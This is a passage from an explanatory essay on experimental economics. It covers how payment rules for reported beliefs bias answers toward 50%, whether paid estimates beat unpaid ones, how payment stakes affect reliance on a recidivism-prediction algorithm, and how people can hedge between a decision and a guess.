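| The chance of winning attached to every answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A short description of the procedure | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that an accurate answer gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Students gave wrong answers about twice as often when they saw exactly how much an honest answer would earn them. Most of the extra wrong answers were between the true chance and 50%.

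The payoffs may explain this. If the chance of red is 80%, a student who reports 80% wins with probability 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. If she reports 70%, these become 91% and 51%. Her overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%, which costs her eight cents on average, but the lower report looks like a good deal because she gives up five points if the urn is red and gains fifteen if it is blue. The calculator, which did this sum for the students, removed some of the errors but not all.

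Another 60 students started without the details but learned after each round what chance of winning their answers had given them. They gave wrong answers 21.7% of the time in the first two rounds and 34.2% in the last two. This is good evidence that learning about the payoffs caused the errors, because the same people made more errors as they learned. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed that answers shifted towards the centre, but it reused the original data and so did not test whether other people would behave the same way.

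This bias can hide real differences between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of competition in which men were more confident than women that they would come first in a contest. The gap in confidence, adjusted for performance, was 15 percentage points when participants weren't given details of the rule, but only 4 points and no longer statistically significant when they were. A researcher who used this rule to compare estimates of a predictor's accuracy might likewise miss a real effect of explanations or feedback, or mistake overconfident people for well-calibrated ones if those who believed 80% said 70%.

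The earlier version of the competition study paid $1 for correctly naming one's rank, and its results resembled those of the group without details. Danz and colleagues had expected this, because people can easily understand such a prize and cannot use it to insure themselves. This somewhat supports simple rewards like those Bauer and colleagues used, even though a tolerance band has less attractive mathematical properties.

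### Paid and unpaid estimates

Economists disagree about whether payment improves the beliefs people report. Danz and colleagues write that properly designed payments have outperformed unpaid questions, but Charness and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable evidence that complex payments systematically outperform them.

The two teams cite the same experiment, by Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen, who asked players in a bargaining game about each other's behaviour. Paid answers fitted the players' own decisions better, but unpaid answers were more consistent, in that the stated chances of an event and its opposite came closer to adding up to 100%. The average paid and unpaid answers hardly differed in accuracy. The teams therefore disagree partly about what makes a stated belief good. Fit with decisions matters a great deal for a study of reliance, but accuracy matters more for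 a study of calibration.

Other comparisons are also mixed. When people estimated how often a wheel of fortune would land on blue, paying them by the quadratic rule did not change their average estimate, and after the first few rounds it did not change how much evidence they gathered. In a study of confidence in visual judgements, however, some unpaid participants left the slider at its starting value of 75%. Payment can therefore help when a question is tedious and an easy default is available.

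Online studies suggest the same. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* compared a flat fee with the binarised rule and another lottery-based method. When participants had been told the chances, average accuracy did not differ between the methods, and the flat fee took the least time. A newer study by Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon, summarised in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, also suggests that the theoretical advantages of complex rules do not always produce better data.

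Most of this research concerns complicated payment rules. Charness and colleagues suspect that simple rewards, such as tolerance bands, produce better estimates than no payment, but they found very few studies that tested this.

No published experiment appears to have compared paid with unpaid estimates of how accurately an algorithm predicts cooperation. Payment doesn't remove every error people make about algorithms, however. Dreyfuss and Raux paid for estimates of ChatGPT's success, and participants still wrongly expected it to struggle with the questions that people find hard.

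Researchers could test the effect of payment directly and cheaply by showing everyone the same forecasts and randomly varying whether a good guess earns nothing, ten cents or five dollars. If higher payments made the guesses less scattered but left the average unchanged, payment would mainly be reducing carelessness. If the average moved as well, people would be reasoning differently when more money was at stake.

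### Stakes in the decision itself

In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) varied the payment for decisions that an algorithm was meant to help with, which is different from paying for guesses about the algorithm. Their 493 online participants read descriptions of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would be re-arrested within three years. They then saw an algorithm's prediction and could revise their own.

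In the final 15 cases, one group earned 36 cents for correctly predicting a re-arrest and 18 cents for correctly predicting none. A second group had these amounts reversed, and a third earned 27 cents for either correct prediction. To earn as much as possible, someone in the first group should predict a re-arrest whenever its chance is above one third, and someone in the second only when it is above two thirds. Changing the payments moves this threshold, much as changing the payoffs in a trust game moves the break-even point.

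Payment had little effect on participants' predictions. Before seeing the algorithm's prediction, all three groups predicted a re-arrest in 57% to 59% of cases, and payment did not detectably affect how much they relied on the algorithm afterwards. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain this, because 90% of participants correctly reported the rewards at the end.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the bonuses may have been too small, although they had already raised them after finding no effect in a pilot study of loan repayment. The experiment also didn't test higher overall stakes, since the two rewards averaged 27 cents in every group. It shows that people may ignore modest changes in the cost of each kind of error, so it isn't safe to assume that investors calculate their break-even point.

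The "homophily" in the title is the idea that people rely more on an algorithm that tends to agree with them. Participants had earlier judged 15 cases, and the researchers had arranged for the algorithm to agree with each participant on nine, five or one of the ten hardest. The amount of agreement had little effect on later reliance. Showing participants the outcomes of those earlier cases reduced their reliance, whereas feedback had increased it in the speed-dating experiment. The hard cases were those on which two models disagreed, so the algorithm was probably right about only half of them, and participants with feedback could see that.

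### Hedging between the game and the guess

If people earn money from both a decision and a guess, they can use one to insure the other. Suppose an investor believes that a "will repay" forecast has a 70% chance of being right. She can invest her 10 MU as before, and she also earns 5 MU if she correctly guesses whether the forecast will prove right.

If she invests, honestly saying "right" leaves her with 25 MU or nothing, while saying "wrong" leaves her with 20 MU or 5 MU. The honest answer pays more on average, 17.5 MU compared with 15.5 MU. But the dishonest answer is better by the square-root rule for a cautious person, because she can't end with nothing.

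The payment can also change her decision. Without it, this cautious investor needs a repayment chance of about 71% to invest, so she would keep her money. The payment makes investing and betting against the forecast her best plan. A researcher would then see her follow a forecast that she apparently considered wrong, and might conclude that her beliefs have little to do with her behaviour.

Charness and colleagues report mixed experimental evidence of hedging. In one experiment, the more people had bet on an event, the more they distorted the probability they reported for it. Several other experiments found no clear sign of hedging. Not paying for guesses may not prevent distortion, because people can still adjust an unpaid answer to justify a selfish choice.

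Hedging was probably a minor problem in Bauer and colleagues' trust game. The guess covered ten forecasts, but the investor's pay depended on one randomly chosen round, so a low guess was poor insurance against a bad investment. According to the printed instructions, investors also made their guesses after all twenty decisions, so the guesses could not change those decisions. Borrowers had even less reason to hedge, because they chose their own repayment and knew what they would earn from the game if the investor trusted them.

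Researchers can largely remove the incentive to hedge by randomly choosing whether to pay for the decision or the guess. The cautious investor is then never paid for both, so betting against the forecast no longer protects her investment.
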